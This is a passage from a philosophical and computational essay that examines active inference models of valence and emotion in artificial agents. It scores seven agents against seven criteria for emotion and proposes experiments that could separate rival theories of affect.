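A defender of affective charge could fairly reply that its link with dopamine is a separate hypothesis and the brain may compute it some other way, but then the dopamine findings would no longer support the theory. The human evidence is also less clear than the animal evidence, since the dopamine-boosting drug that Eldar and colleagues describe made people happier about some rewards. Happiness ratings may well combine wanting and liking.

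Another difficulty, raised by Carruthers, is that positive and negative valence depend on largely distinct brain networks. In his deliberately simplified summary, positive valence involves the ventral striatum and parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, while negative valence mostly involves the amygdala, the anterior insula and other parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. He concludes that positive and negative valence don't lie on a single scale with a neutral midpoint, although people can compare them and trade one against the other.

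−F′, affective charge and δ are each a single number that can be positive or negative, so a small pleasure and a small pain could cancel out. But a person can enjoy a good meal while feeling an aching back. Joffily and Coricelli's model can allow for this because it calculates valence separately at each level. Hesp and colleagues' rat can't, because its valence state is either positive or negative, and being unsure which is different from being in both. A designer could fix this by giving the rat two hidden states, one for how well things are going and one for how badly. Separate networks also don't rule out a single total, since another part of the brain could calculate one from both.

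### Evaluations and commands

Philosophers disagree about what information or instruction a state with valence carries. Evaluativists, including Carruthers, think valence represents something as good or bad. A creature doesn't need the concept of goodness for this. Carruthers compares it to the sense of roughly how many things are in view, which many animals have without being able to count. In his version, valence represents adaptive value, such as the benefit of food or the threat of injury.

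Imperativists think valence is a command. According to Carruthers, Barlassina and Hayward hold that a pleasant experience has the content "more of me!" and an unpleasant one "less of me!", where "me" is the experience itself. This view is attractive partly because it explains directly why pain motivates people, since a command already calls for action, whereas an evaluation has to influence a decision first.

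Carruthers offers three main arguments against the view that valence is a command. First, valence carries information about adaptive value, and he thinks this is enough to explain its role in learning and decisions without commands. Second, if valence were a command to act, we would expect to find it in brain regions that plan movements or maintain goals, but it mostly occurs elsewhere. Third, people stare at gruesome accidents, although the command "less of me!" should make them look away.

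The last argument isn't decisive, because something else, such as curiosity, could override the command. Imperativists also offer moods as a counterexample, since moods can be bad without being about anything. Carruthers replies that a depressed person may look at a blue sky, notice that it gives her no pleasure, and find that fact bad in itself. This sounds true of some depression, but it is less clear that every bad mood needs a second judgement of this kind.

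Either theory can account for steady pain, even when the pain is expected. A brain can keep representing an injury as bad, or keep commanding "less of this!", for as long as the injury lasts.

Affective charge fits more naturally with evaluativism. A negative charge lowers the agent's confidence in its action model, which is much like learning that the model is doing badly. It is not a command to end the current experience. But things other than her action model can go badly for a person. The man with the toothache may still be in pain while following an excellent plan to see a dentist he fully trusts.

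−F′, affective charge and δ all fail as complete definitions of valence, because each can be zero while someone is in pain. Comparing progress with expectations delays this failure until the person stops expecting to improve. Pattisapu and colleagues' definition also fails, but only because it subtracts the expected value from how much the agent prefers what it now observes. That preference stays low throughout the toothache.

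These quantities are more plausible as inputs to valence. A person in steady pain feels better when the pain starts to ease, and worse when her plan for treating it fails. Hesp and colleagues' valence state is the easiest of these proposals to repair, because their agent already infers its valence from evidence, and a designer can add more kinds of evidence without changing what the state is. The evidence would then include both affective charge and how much the agent is hurting.

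## Which agents meet architectural criteria for emotion

If a designer repaired the simulated rat so that it inferred its valence from both affective charge and pain, its valence state would be more convincing, but it still might not have emotions. A frightened animal stops what it was doing, watches whatever frightened it and stays wary afterwards. Several researchers have described how a mind has to be organized for this to happen. Most were writing about people, but their descriptions can also serve as criteria for judging artificial agents.

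### Emotion as interruption

A mind that can do only a few things at once needs a way to stop one task and start another. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, pointed out that such a mind can end a task once the result is good enough or too much time has passed, then turn to the next goal in a queue. This is too slow when something dangerous appears, so the mind also needs an interrupt system, which Simon identified with emotion.

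Part of an interrupt system must keep checking for urgent needs while the rest of the mind works, and the system must be able to set the current task aside. These needs may come from the surroundings (a loud noise), the body (hunger) or memory (a worrying association).

Simon expected emotion to fade with practice. A beginner on a bicycle who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to watch the road. As she improves, she breaks off less often and shows less emotion. This fits theories that tie feeling to prediction error, since she can predict much more of what the bicycle will do. Simon didn't try to explain what emotions feel like. He assumed feelings come from bodily arousal, and he admitted his theory probably doesn't cover the intense emotion people can feel when listening to music.

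An active inference agent can respond to emergencies without an interrupt system if it chooses again after every action, as van Oostrum and colleagues' agent does. A rabbit built this way would reconsider feeding one step after the fox appeared. Interruption matters more for an agent that would otherwise continue what it was doing, for example because each decision requires a tree search too long to repeat at every step. The simulated rat's valence state can't interrupt anything during a trial, because it changes only between trials.

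### Concerns and control precedence

Frijda, Ridderinkhof and Rietveld (2014) argue in *Impulsive action* that an event arouses emotion only if it bears on one of a person's concerns, which are things she cares about, such as survival, self-esteem, belonging to a group and knowing the truth. Interruption alone isn't enough, since a doorbell can interrupt someone without arousing emotion. A person appraises, mostly automatically and in a fraction of a second, whether an event helps or harms her concerns.

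The appraisal makes a person ready to change their relation to something, for example by getting away from it in fear or opposing it in anger. Many actions can serve the same aim. An angry man can hurt or intimidate his opponent by kicking, shouting insults or turning his back.

Emotions also tend to take control of what a person does and attends to, which Frijda and colleagues call control precedence. An emotional person persists until she reaches some end state, resumes after interruptions, and pays too much attention to whatever fits what she is doing. She may go on reproaching someone who has already apologized. People's ratings of these features for a past episode correlate with how intense they say the emotion was.

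In *Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues list more components, adding bodily responses and expressive behaviour to appraisal and readiness for action. Readiness for action is too easy a test by itself. Almost any neural network that selects actions could pass it, because some actions are always closer to being selected than others. Concerns and control precedence are much harder to satisfy.

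### Emotions as side effects

Sloman and Croucher argue in *Why robots will have emotions* (1981) that emotions come from interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions, for example when the violation of one motive disturbs the processes that serve another. A robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world would need quick, fairly stupid alarms that could override its slower reasoning, and any robot with such alarms could get into emotional states.

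Sloman and Croucher argued that intelligence requires certain mechanisms, and that these mechanisms can produce emotions as a side effect. Sloman later complained that many readers took this to mean that intelligence requires emotions. He thinks emotions in the disruptive sense often get in the way of sensible decisions.

If emotions come from interactions, a designer can't add one by adding a part. Sloman (2004) warns in *What Are Emotion Theories About?* that an architecture with a box labelled "emotion" may beg the question, and the same complaint applies to a hidden state labelled "valence". One way to avoid this problem is to specify first what a state is supposed to do and then measure whether it does so, roughly as Scheutz proposes in *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*.

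Sloman also objects to theories that make every emotion brief, because grief and jealousy can last for years. They lie dormant for most of that time and return when something reminds the person of her loss or when other demands on her attention subside.

### Seven criteria

These accounts, together with some from active inference, suggest seven criteria:

1. Own concerns. The agent judges events by what they mean for things it cares about, as Frijda and colleagues require.
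2. A common signed signal. The agent has one quantity, positive or negative, for how well things are going in any domain. George Deane, in *Consciousness in active inference*, describes valence as a common currency that lets an agent choose between competing plans.
3. Persistence. The agent's state outlasts the event that caused it.
4. Control. The state affects what the agent attends to, how it learns and what it chooses.
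5. A body or resource. The agent has to keep something within limits, such as its blood sugar. Deane, Miller and Wilkinson (2020), in *Losing Ourselves*, trace an organism's goals back to variables of this kind.
6. An object. The state is about a particular thing, as fear of a bear is about the bear.
7. A usable representation. The agent has a belief about its own state and can act on it. *Simulating Emotions* (2019) connects this with deciding how to regulate an emotion.

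None of the theories requires all seven criteria. Simon's interrupt system, for example, needs no belief about itself, and Frijda and colleagues note that people often don't know why they love or hate something. The last criterion matters a lot here because Hesp and colleagues' rat does best on it.

### How seven agents score

The first four agents in the table maximize reward. A simple value learner stores a value for each state or action and corrects it using the reward prediction error, δ. An actor-critic agent uses δ to train both a critic, which estimates values, and an actor, which selects actions. World-model agents such as Dreamer, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, also learn to predict their environment and train the actor and critic on imagined futures. The fourth agent has a mood variable like the one in Eldar and Niv's model.

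The other three are active inference agents. The first has a fixed policy precision, γ. The second updates γ using affective charge (AC). The third, Hesp and colleagues' rat, also infers a valence state.

| Agent | Own concerns | Common signed signal | Persistence | Control | Body or resource | Object | Usable representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple value learner | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
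| Actor-critic agent | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| World-model agent | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Reward learner with mood | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Active inference, fixed γ | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Active inference, updated γ | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Active inference, inferred valence | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |

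All seven agents evaluate outcomes using rewards or preferences that a programmer chose, so it is debatable whether these are the agents' own concerns.

Both δ and AC are signed signals that work in any domain. An agent with a fixed γ can compare policies by their expected free energy, G, but it doesn't calculate whether things are turning out better or worse than it expected.

A value learner uses each prediction error δ once and then discards it, so a bad surprise changes its values but creates no separate state that persists. Mood and the valence state both carry over to later events. An updated policy precision γ can last for several steps within a trial but does not carry over to the next trial.

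No agent fully meets the control criterion. δ affects learning, mood also affects learning by distorting rewards, and γ affects choice. In Joffily and Coricelli's model, valence sets the learning rate, but the agent makes no choices. The rat in a negative state relies less on its forecasts, but it doesn't watch the arm where it was shocked or keep returning to the subject, as a person would if the emotion had control precedence.

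None of these agents has a body to maintain. The rat's food doesn't nourish it, and the rat would complete all 64 trials even if it never ate. Timmer's Hydar would do better on this criterion because it has bodily needs.

The active inference agents meet the criterion that emotion be directed at an object slightly less well than the value learner does. The value learner's δ corrects the value of a particular state or action, which is a weak kind of direction, whereas γ and the valence state apply to the rat's whole action model. The program represents where the rat was shocked and that the rat is probably in a negative state, but it doesn't connect the two. The social model that keeps a separate confidence estimate for each partner comes closer to distrust of a particular partner.

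The rat best meets the representation criterion because it infers its valence and can be unsure or wrong about it. The mood learner uses its mood but has no way to check it. An agent that updates γ estimates its own confidence, which meets part of the criterion.

Dreamer's world model does not improve its result in the table, but it matters on Broekens's theory that hope and fear are prediction errors about imagined events. Dreamer calculates such errors when it trains its actor and critic on imagined futures. But when it acts, it follows what the actor has learned, so it may not be imagining anything when fear would be useful.

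The marks are rough, and adding them up wouldn't be useful because the criteria aren't equally important. Still, active inference alone clearly doesn't bring an agent close to having emotions. An active inference agent with a fixed γ meets fewer of the criteria than a simple value learner does. The reward learner with a mood variable and the agent with an inferred valence state get similar marks, and which looks better depends mainly on how much weight is given to self-representation.

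In 2025, researchers at the company VERSES and their collaborators presented AXIOM, an active inference agent far more capable than the simulated rat. It learns simple video games within 10,000 steps by representing the screen as a set of objects. AXIOM evaluates its plans by expected reward and information gain, but its published design includes neither updates to policy precision nor an inferred valence state. It would therefore score about the same on the criteria as the agent with a fixed γ. AXIOM uses Bayesian model reduction, the rat's technique for inferring valence, but only to simplify its model of the game.

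### The same state in a reward learner

The best argument for active inference is that valence and its role both follow from the model. Once an agent treats γ as something to infer, it has to calculate AC, and AC changes how closely the agent follows its forecasts. In Eldar and Niv's model, by contrast, a designer adds a mood variable and chooses a formula by which it distorts rewards.

But δ also follows from the value learner's model. The learner uses δ to correct its values and can't learn without it. Each framework therefore supplies one signed signal with one built-in function. The rat differs because it infers a state that affects its later choices, and Hesp and colleagues had to add both the state and its effect as an upper level.

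A designer could add the same level to a reward learner. Suppose the agent has two hidden states, "going well" and "going badly". It assumes that prediction errors (δ) average +0.2 in the first and −0.2 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. Each trial then multiplies the odds of "going well" by exp(1.6δ). Finding an empty arm (δ = −0.79) favours "going badly" by 3.5 to 1, and finding food (δ = +0.21) favours "going well" by 1.4 to 1.

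If the agent starts with odds of 2 to 1 that things are going well, an empty arm lowers the probability from 0.67 to 0.36. With the rat's probabilities of changing state, that probability then rises to 0.48 by the start of the next trial. If the agent then uses this belief as the rat does, with the rat's β values of 0.5 and 2.0 for the two states, its inverse temperature would fall from 1 to 0.78, so its next choice would be somewhat more random.

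This agent has a persistent state that affects both learning and choice, and the agent can be wrong about that state. It would match the rat on every criterion in the table except having an object, where it would do slightly better because its δ still corrects particular values.

The reward learner now infers a hidden state about itself from probabilistic evidence, so a defender of active inference could object that it has become partly an active inference agent. There is some truth in this, but the new level requires only Bayes' rule. The agent doesn't calculate expected free energy, has no distribution over preferred observations and places no value on information.

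The active inference version needs fewer parameters, though. In the rat, the two values of β determine both how AC counts as evidence and how the valence state affects choice. The reward learner needs two averages and a standard deviation for the evidence, and two more numbers for the effect. The rat's rule also has a justification, since its new γ better predicts the policies it ended up with. Nothing in reinforcement learning explains why a run of disappointments should make choices more random by exactly this amount. These are good reasons for a modeller to prefer active inference, but they don't show that the reward learner is a weaker candidate for emotion.

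### Whose concerns?

Every agent in the table got only a "partly" for having its own concerns, and even that may be too generous. If a programmer swapped the simulated rat's preferences for food and shocks, the rat would learn to seek shocks, and it would infer a positive valence state once it could find them reliably. It would be no worse off, because neither food nor shocks affect whether the program keeps running, whereas a real rat that preferred shocks to food would soon die.

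One reply is that animals don't choose their preferences either. Rats got their hunger from natural selection, just as the simulated rat got its preference for food from a programmer. If concerns had to come from the agent itself, no animal's hunger would count as a concern.

However, the objection can be about what depends on a preference rather than where the preference came from. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, ask how an artificial agent could be the source of its own values. They begin with two design principles that Froese and Ziemke had proposed earlier, autonomy and adaptivity. A living thing is autonomous because it consists of processes that keep one another going, and it falls apart if they stop. It is adaptive because it acts in advance to avoid conditions that would destroy it. Food is good for such a creature whatever an observer thinks,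 because the creature would soon die without it.

A machine that continually rebuilds itself is very hard to make, so Kiverstein and colleagues take up Di Paolo's easier proposal that robots could acquire habits. A habit such as smoking can sustain itself even though it harms the smoker, because each cigarette strengthens the pattern that leads to the next. The pattern fades if she stops. A robot with such habits could judge situations by whether they let those habits continue. These norms would come from the robot's own history rather than from a programmer.

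Active inference agents already have a habit term, E, which could grow with use. Suppose the rat counts its trips to each arm, starting from 1 for each, and uses the proportions as its habits. After eight trips to the left, the counts are 9 and 1, so the log habit for left is higher by ln 9, or 2.2. This is as large as the gap between the rat's log preferences for food and for an empty arm. If trips counted for less over time, the habit would also fade without regular use.

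But this wouldn't give the rat a concern. If both arms have the same G and something blocks the left one, the rat's beliefs shift to the right-hand policy and AC is zero. Losing the habit is neither good nor bad for the rat. For the habit to matter in the way Kiverstein and colleagues want, losing it would have to raise G. A designer could add a preference for continuing habits to make this happen, but it would again come from the designer.

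Kiverstein and colleagues don't think that minimizing free energy is enough. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam fall into step, and a scientist can describe each as inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference, and reserve "adaptive" active inference for systems that select actions by their expected free energy. Their example of an adaptive system is a bacterium simulated by Tschantz and colleagues, which moves forwards when it expects to find food and tumbles in a new direction when that looks more valuable. Kiverstein's group interprets changes in the bacterium's free energy as feedback about how well it is doing, and connects this with the theories that equate valence with such changes.

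The bacterium shows that an agent can steer by feedback of this kind, but not that the agent has concerns of its own, because researchers built its preference for food into its model. Kiverstein and colleagues present it as an example of behavioural autonomy, not biological autonomy. They also acknowledge that most active inference models specify in advance which policies the agent can consider. The designer of such a model therefore chooses the agent's options as well as its preferences.

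Some critics doubt that the free-energy principle could describe an agent with concerns. Aguilera and colleagues argue that its mathematics holds only when agent and environment influence each other symmetrically, whereas a living thing regulates the exchange in its own favour. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that a system which keeps returning to the same set of states does not retain its history, so it could never acquire habits in the required sense. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that these models are idealizations, and that a real system can break their assumptions for a while and still fit them on average. They concede that their account of autonomy is informal and that others still have to build the formal models.

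A designer could more directly give a program something to lose by having each pellet add a little computing time and shutting the program down for good when its time ran out. Swapping its preferences for food and shocks would then be fatal, as it would be for a real rat. The program would regulate a resource, and its preference for food would arguably be a concern. The case would still be weaker than for an animal, because the designer could easily change the shutdown rule. The same addition would work just as well for a reward learner, so the problem of concerns doesn't favor either framework.

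### A concept of self

Jiang and Luo set a higher standard. They divide emotional processing into three stages. First, older parts of the brain unconsciously combine signals from the body and the senses into a rapid response that promotes survival. Then the cortex interprets this response in context, for example by working out whether something is dangerous. Subjective feeling comes only in the third stage, when the person relates the situation to her concept of herself.

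They formalize this with a world-model and a self-model. The world-model gives an event a value, based partly on similar things the person knows about and partly on signals from her body, and subtracts the value she predicted. The self-model then searches her memories of her own life for the most relevant version of herself, SR, and the valence that went with it, V(SR). Valence is

V = α × (self-prediction error) × SR + β × V(SR)

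where α and β are weights. Suppose a student who thinks of herself as clever fails an exam. The world-model registers a result worse than predicted. The self-model retrieves, say, an earlier failure and the shame that went with it, and compares how she now sees herself with how she expected to.

The account explains well why the same exam result can crush one student and hardly bother another, but its formula has the same trouble giving valence a sign as the similar one that Hinrichs and colleagues use, because the self-prediction error is a distance and so never negative. Jiang and Luo also describe SR as a representation of the self, and it isn't clear how multiplying a distance by a representation gives a degree of goodness or badness. The clearest source of a sign is V(SR), the remembered valence, but that came from applying the formula to an earlier episode, which leaves the first sign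 unexplained. Bodily signals would be the natural source for it, but Jiang and Luo put them in the world-model, where they think nothing has subjective value.

None of the seven agents in the table meets this standard. The mirror agent has a belief about its own mood, but it has no memories of its life and no concept of what kind of agent it is. The standard also seems to exclude newborns and probably rats. Jiang and Luo could accept this and say that a newborn's distress is a survival response without feeling, but many people will take that as a reason to reject the theory.

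In *Losing Ourselves*, Deane and colleagues compare depersonalization, in which people feel detached from themselves, with the selfless states that some meditators seek. Depersonalization often brings fear and hopelessness, while meditators associate selfless states with lasting peace and joy. Strong valence can therefore accompany a weakened sense of self. This is some evidence against Jiang and Luo's view, but it is not decisive, because Deane and colleagues are concerned with the basic sense of self in everyday experience. A meditator could lose that for a while and still have her memories and her concept of who she is.

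### Do such agents feel anything?

An agent could meet all seven criteria and still feel nothing, unless feeling is just a matter of being organized in the right way, as some active inference researchers think.

Deane ties consciousness to confidence in one's own action model. Critics of predictive theories have demanded that a theory of consciousness specify which systems other than awake humans are conscious, and Deane takes up this demand in *Consciousness in active inference*. He looks to sensory attenuation, in which a brain turns down signals caused by its own movements. This is the usual explanation of why people can't tickle themselves. Attenuation requires the brain to distinguish what it controls from what it doesn't, so Deane treats complex forms of it as a clue that a creature is conscious.

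Deane's theory excludes programs with a single γ, and it also excludes the simulated rat because the rat doesn't attenuate anything. These exclusions are a merit of the theory, since it would be hard to believe that every agent with a γ is conscious.

The evidence for the theory comes from people. Deane and colleagues explain depersonalization as an inferred loss of control across all areas of life, after which the world no longer seems to invite action and can look flat. If they are right, confidence in one's own actions strongly affects what experience is like. But everyone with depersonalization is conscious, so the evidence concerns how confidence changes experience, not whether confidence produces it.

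Mark Solms and Karl Friston argued in a 2018 paper that consciousness is fundamentally feeling, that it depends more on the brainstem than the cortex, and that it arises from keeping a living body within its limits. On this view, the rat also fails, but because it has no needs. Hydar would be a better candidate, although its hunger is also only a number that a program is written to keep near a target.

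A common reply is that modelling a feeling isn't the same as having one. The sociologist Sherry Turkle grants that simulated thinking may be thinking, but maintains that "simulated feeling is never feeling". *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution* traces this contrast to Descartes, who separated a reasoning mind from a body that produces emotions. Cognitive science inherited the idea that thought is abstract and can therefore run on any suitable machine, while feeling belongs to the body. Someone who rejects Descartes's division needs another reason to treat thinking and feeling differently. This weakens Turkle's claim, but it gives no reason to believe that any particular program feels.

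The reply clearly succeeds against some models. The agent in *Simulating Emotions* works out whether it is sad, afraid, angry or happy by choosing what to attend to. It learns whether its current feeling is pleasant or unpleasant only by attending to valence, and the simulation supplies that feeling as an observation. *Simulating Emotions* distinguishes producing an emotional response from representing it, and models only the representation. The agent could therefore conclude that it is afraid when nothing in it functions as fear.

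In Hesp and colleagues' rat, the valence state depends on how the rat's planning has gone and changes what the rat does next, so it is more than a description. A functionalist, who thinks that an emotion is whatever plays the right role in a mind, could count this state as a very limited relative of emotion. To come closer to emotion on this view, the rat would most obviously need control over attention, valence that is about something, and something to lose. Someone who thinks that feeling requires a living body would say that these additions make no difference.

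## How the claims can be tested

Supporters of active inference accounts of valence often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. At least four different claims are involved.

| Claim | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The free-energy principle | Any system that stays distinct from its surroundings can be modelled as minimizing free energy | A mistake in the mathematics |
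| A model of human affect | People feel better when their affective charge is positive | Ratings of feelings that a rival model predicts better |
| A claim about the brain | Dopamine signals policy precision | Recordings or drug effects that don't follow precision |
| A claim about artificial agents | Active inference agents meet the criteria for emotion better than reward-maximizing agents do | A reward-maximizing agent that meets them equally well |

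Krupnik cites a simulation and a brain-imaging study as evidence that bursts of dopamine encode changes in policy precision, and adds that these changes can be read as affective charge (AC). The simulation contained no dopamine and the imaging study included no reports of how participants felt, so neither shows that AC is linked to feelings.

Some models of affect make predictions that could prove false. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* describes a 2019 simulation by Smith and colleagues in which agents learned emotion concepts during a simulated childhood. Agents that had experienced mostly one emotion, such as sadness, were later worse at inferring their emotions, even after they had experienced others. If people with childhoods similarly dominated by one emotion inferred their emotions as accurately as everyone else, that would count against the model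 but not against the free-energy principle.

### Can the free-energy principle be wrong?

*On Bayesian mechanics* defends the free energy principle as a piece of mathematics, like the principle of stationary action in physics, rather than an empirical theory. Scientists use the principle of stationary action to derive equations of motion for particular systems, and they can test those equations once they link the terms to something measurable. Even then, a test usually shows how well the data support a model, and seldom refutes one outright.

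The same paper accepts that the principle applies to stones and can't distinguish living systems from non-living ones or conscious systems from unconscious ones. If so, it also can't show that one artificial agent has emotions and another doesn't.

In *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, Mangalam (2025) criticizes the wider idea that brains work by Bayesian inference, including the free-energy principle. Researchers can rarely observe a person's priors, so they often fit them to the data afterwards and can adjust them to explain almost any behaviour. Mangalam considers this flexibility a serious defect. He also complains that key terms change meaning. For example, "precision" can refer to the gain of neurons in one context and to felt confidence in another.

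The standard answer to the dark-room problem appeals to what creatures already expect. *The Problems with Prediction* raises a related worry about this answer. If researchers can explain any behaviour by adding a suitable prior, the explanation has little content.

The two sides agree that no experiment could refute the free energy principle by itself. Mangalam's criticism does more damage to the models built with it, including models of valence, than to the principle. The rabbit's AC was −1.76 when the fox entered its model through F, but would have been zero if the fox had entered through G. A researcher who chose between these models after seeing how frightened rabbits behave could explain either result. Publishing the model, including its policies and priors, before collecting the data would prevent this.

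### Dopamine and expected precision

The best-known test of the claim about the brain is a study by Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2014), *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*. They scanned people playing a game in which players could accept an initial offer of 9–15 or 29–35 pence, or wait for 80 pence. If they waited, the 80 pence might appear, the original offer might remain, or they might lose everything. Games lasted four or eight steps, and waiting became riskier towards the end.

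They recruited 26 people and analysed data from 24, excluding two who failed to respond in too many games. Everyone practised for an hour before entering the scanner, so they already knew the odds.

In the model, precision rises when the high offer appears and falls when the low offer disappears. The substantia nigra and ventral tegmental area contain about 90 per cent of the dopamine neurons that project to other regions, and activity in both areas increased with the model's estimate of expected precision. When the researchers added expected value and the current offer to the analysis, precision still had a significant effect in the ventral tegmental area and a marginal one in the substantia nigra. Neither expected value nor the offer had a significant effect in these regions.

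The obvious rival explanation is reward prediction error, δ. A player who expects 40 pence has a δ of +40 when the high offer appears and −40 when she loses the offer, so δ and precision move together. Schwartenbeck and colleagues reply that prediction errors are used for learning values, and their players had nothing left to learn. They add that precision would explain why dopamine responses resemble δ, since in their model precision rises whenever expected value does.

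This reply isn't conclusive, because a fully trained rat still has a δ of +0.19 when an unpredicted light signals food. The analysis controlled for expected value and the current offer, but not for δ.

The result also supports theories of valence less than it seems to. AC is a change in confidence, and the effects of changes in precision didn't survive correction for the number of brain regions tested. The study also used an older rule for precision:

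γ = α / (1 − v)

Here α sets the person's usual level of confidence and v is the average value of her policies, which is never above zero. If α is 8 and v is −1, γ is 4. If the value of every policy then drops by 2, γ falls to 2. Under Hesp and colleagues' rule, the same drop would leave γ unchanged because AC would be zero. Evidence for one rule is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other.

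*Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* notes that the precision account of dopamine can also explain why people react faster when more dopamine is available. A drug trial without rewards could distinguish this account from a plain reward prediction error account better than a scan could. If dopamine signals precision, a drug that boosts dopamine should make people choose the more informative of two unrewarded cues more consistently. The reward prediction error account does not predict this.

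### Choices and feelings

Studies of choice offer some support for active inference. In the waiting game, a model that assigned value to keeping options open explained 81 per cent of the variance in choices, compared with 78 per cent for one that only maximized expected utility. It did better for 21 of the 24 people. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* reports that active inference also explained the choices of 25 people in a gambling task better than reinforcement learning did.

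The active inference model in the gambling study had a separate weight for each of the three terms in its expected free energy, while the reinforcement learning models had no comparable weights for information. A reinforcement learning model with an information bonus would make the comparison fairer. A reviewer of the version titled *The Neural Correlates of Ambiguity and Risk in Human Decision-Making* also asked the researchers to compare the model's predictions directly with people's choices, instead of relying on model-comparison scores.

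No study appears to have fitted AC, or any other active inference formula for valence, to people's ratings of their feelings and compared it with a reward model. *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference* comes close by combining an active inference model with ratings, but the ratings were of workload, and the researchers used them to check that people had tried harder when asked to. Studies that do fit models to mood, such as *Mood computational mechanisms underlying increased risk behavior in adolescent suicidal patients*, base those models on rewards, expected values and prediction errors.

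*Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (2026) provides the most useful recent evidence. It separates three theories, in which feelings depend on the reward itself, the prediction error, or a comparison with what another choice would have brought. For example, a reward of 1 might raise a person's rating of their feelings by 0.7, while an expectation of 1 lowers it by 0.3. A prediction error theory requires these effects to be equal and opposite, so it can explain only 0.3 of each. The remaining 0.4 of the reward's effect must come from the reward itself.

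The wording of the rating question could change which theory an experiment on valence supports. In a study of 101 people who rated their general feelings, prediction errors accounted for 50 per cent of the effects, comparisons with the other choice for 24 per cent and reward for 18 per cent. In a study of 191 people who rated how a choice or its outcome had made them feel, reward accounted for 71 per cent and prediction errors for 4 per cent. The tasks also differed, but the researchers had expected the new question to draw attention to reward.

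One of the tested prediction errors is almost the same as AC. It is the reward from the chosen option minus the average reward from both options, weighted by how likely the person was to choose each. If someone chooses an option that pays $3 when the other would have lost her $1, the difference is $0.80 if she was 80 per cent likely to make that choice and $3.20 if she was 20 per cent likely to. This difference equals AC if each option's G is minus its reward and seeing the outcome makes it certain which policy she followed.

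The term accounted for 15 per cent of the effects in the first study and 4 per cent in the second, and the evidence that it had some effect was strong in both. This is modest support for something like affective charge (AC). But the term comes from reinforcement learning, and the tasks didn't test whether people also value information.

A third study, with 421 people, found that people tended to repeat choices that had made them feel good, even after accounting for the money they had won. Hesp and colleagues' model also predicts that good feelings make people follow their forecasts more closely in all their choices. Researchers could test this by fitting the same data with a model in which precision rises after good feelings.

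### How fitting works

An experimenter can't observe a participant's preferences or precision directly, so she has to infer them from the participant's choices. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* (Schwartenbeck and Friston, 2016) describes this as putting one model inside another. The participant has a model of the task, and the experimenter has a model of the participant that includes the participant's model.

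The experimenter first simulates agents with different preferences and precisions. She then looks for the settings that make the participant's real choices most probable, while giving less weight to settings that were implausible from the start. To fit feelings as well, she could borrow the form of the happiness equation:

rating(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ gᵗ⁻ʲ ACⱼ

A researcher could then replace AC with δ and see which version better predicts ratings not used for fitting. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* (Nehrer, Laursen and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that fits active inference models to behaviour and makes it easy to compare them with reinforcement learning models.

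The main difficulty is that different parameter settings can fit the same choices equally well. Suppose a participant chooses between two certain outcomes. Her choice depends only on the precision γ multiplied by the gap in her log preferences, so strong preferences with low precision can produce the same choices as weak preferences with high precision.

| γ | Gap in log preference | Chance of choosing the better outcome | Chance of choosing an informative cue |
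|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Ratings don't solve this problem. If evidence leaves the participant equally likely to be following either policy, AC is −1.52, −0.76 or −0.38 in the three cases, but a different w₁ in each case would produce the same ratings. Later choices between the two outcomes don't help either, because γ falls by the same proportion in all three cases.

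To solve this problem, an experiment on valence should include some choices like those in the last column. It shows how often she would choose a cue with an information gain of 0.5 over a useless one if she had no other reason to prefer either. The value of information doesn't depend on her preferences here, so we can infer γ from these choices.

The waiting game illustrates this problem. For 21 of the 24 players, the estimated sensitivity to money was within 0.005 of the value the researchers had assumed beforehand, which suggests that the choices provided little information about it. The three fitted parameters also correlated with one another across players, with coefficients between 0.48 and 0.66. Schwartenbeck and colleagues take these correlations to show that each parameter makes its own contribution, but the correlations may also mean that one parameter could partly substitute for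 another.

Mood models can also have parameters that are hard to tell apart. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* fixes one parameter in advance because the data couldn't separate it from the others. Researchers can check for this before collecting data by simulating participants with known parameter values and seeing whether fitting recovers them. They should also check that the analysis can tell whole theories apart, by simulating people whose feelings follow δ and confirming that it doesn't favour AC.

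### Four experiments that would separate the theories

One test uses a cue that only removes ambiguity. A participant steers a cursor towards one of two doors, but the cursor drifts, so she can't be sure which door she will reach. Behind one door, a light shows which of two boxes contains a worthless token, while behind the other, the light is random. Her pay is the same whichever door she reaches. She rates her feelings when she sees which door she has reached, before she sees the light.

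In one test, a participant is about to choose between tickets worth £8 and £6 when a coin toss either adds £4 to both or takes £4 from both. The two results are equally surprising, so only their value differs. Affective charge (AC) should be zero after either, because a change that affects every policy equally cancels out. The experimenter should check that participants prefer the better ticket equally strongly in both cases, since the £2 difference may matter more to someone with less money.

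Participants should also rate their confidence in choosing the right ticket. If bad news made them feel worse but left their confidence unchanged, AC would look more like a measure of confidence than of valence.

One test holds pain constant and varies whether participants can hope for relief. A heat pad keeps a participant's arm mildly painful for ten minutes. Because people get used to heat, the experimenter adjusts the temperature to keep the reported intensity of the pain constant, and the participant separately rates how unpleasant it is. Some participants know that the pain won't change, while others know that it fades in some sessions. If feelings depend on progress relative to expectations, participants who hope for relief that doesn't come should feel worse than those who expect none.

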